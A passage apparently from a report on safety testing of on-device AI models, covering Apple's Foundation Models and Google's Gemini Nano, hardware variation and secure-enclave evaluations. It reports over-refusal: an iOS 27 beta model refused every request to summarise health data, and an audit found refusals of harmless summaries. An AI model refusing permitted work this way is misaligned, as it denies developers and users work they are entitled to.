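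Posts on Apple's developer forum give some reason to expect changes. In *Foundation Models*, the maker of a health app reports that summaries of users' glucose and menstrual data worked reliably on iOS 26, but that the second test version of iOS 27 refused every request. The error came from the model, not the guardrails. This is one developer's experience with unfinished software, but the August audit measured the same fault, refusals to write harmless summaries.

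Testers also have to check which of the two models they have. According to an answer in *Foundation Model Variation within the same iOS different hardware*, only the most powerful devices run Core Advanced, while the others run Core. In *Foundation Models tool-calling differs significantly*, a developer ran the same 50 tasks on an iPhone 16 and an iPhone 17 Pro Max with the same test version of iOS 27. The iPhone 16 called outside tools far more often and completed only 30 of the tasks. The developer was testing reliability, but refusals could also differ between the two models, and a safety test on one phone would not reveal the difference.

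### Gemini Nano

No independent safety test of Gemini Nano seems to have been published either. Chung and Badhe audited Nano's privacy documentation but did not test the model's answers. They rated the documented protections level 1, on a scale from 0 to 3, for limiting the data that reaches the model.

Google pays outside groups to test some of its models. According to *Gemini 2.5*, the groups choose their own methods and work independently of Google's internal evaluations. But the programme concentrates on the most capable Gemini models. In mid-2025 it had not yet covered the cheaper Flash models, so it is unlikely to have covered Gemini Nano, a much smaller model that runs on phones.

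Without outside tests, people outside Google have no measured refusal rate, over-refusal rate or error rate for Nano, though this is not evidence that it is unsafe. The same was largely true of Apple's model until Apple opened it to developers. Researchers could use the ready-made functions that Google offers app makers to test Nano for false or biased summaries, as AI Forensics did with Apple's model. They would find it harder to test a proofreading function with a standard list of harmful questions.

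Google has taken part in a trial of another approach. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a Google model that runs on servers, with AILuminate prompts that no model had processed before. The model ran in a secure enclave, a sealed-off environment on a server, which kept the prompts hidden from Google and the model's parameters hidden from the testers. Google could submit Nano to the same kind of test, which would give a violation rate for the model without Android's adapters and filters.
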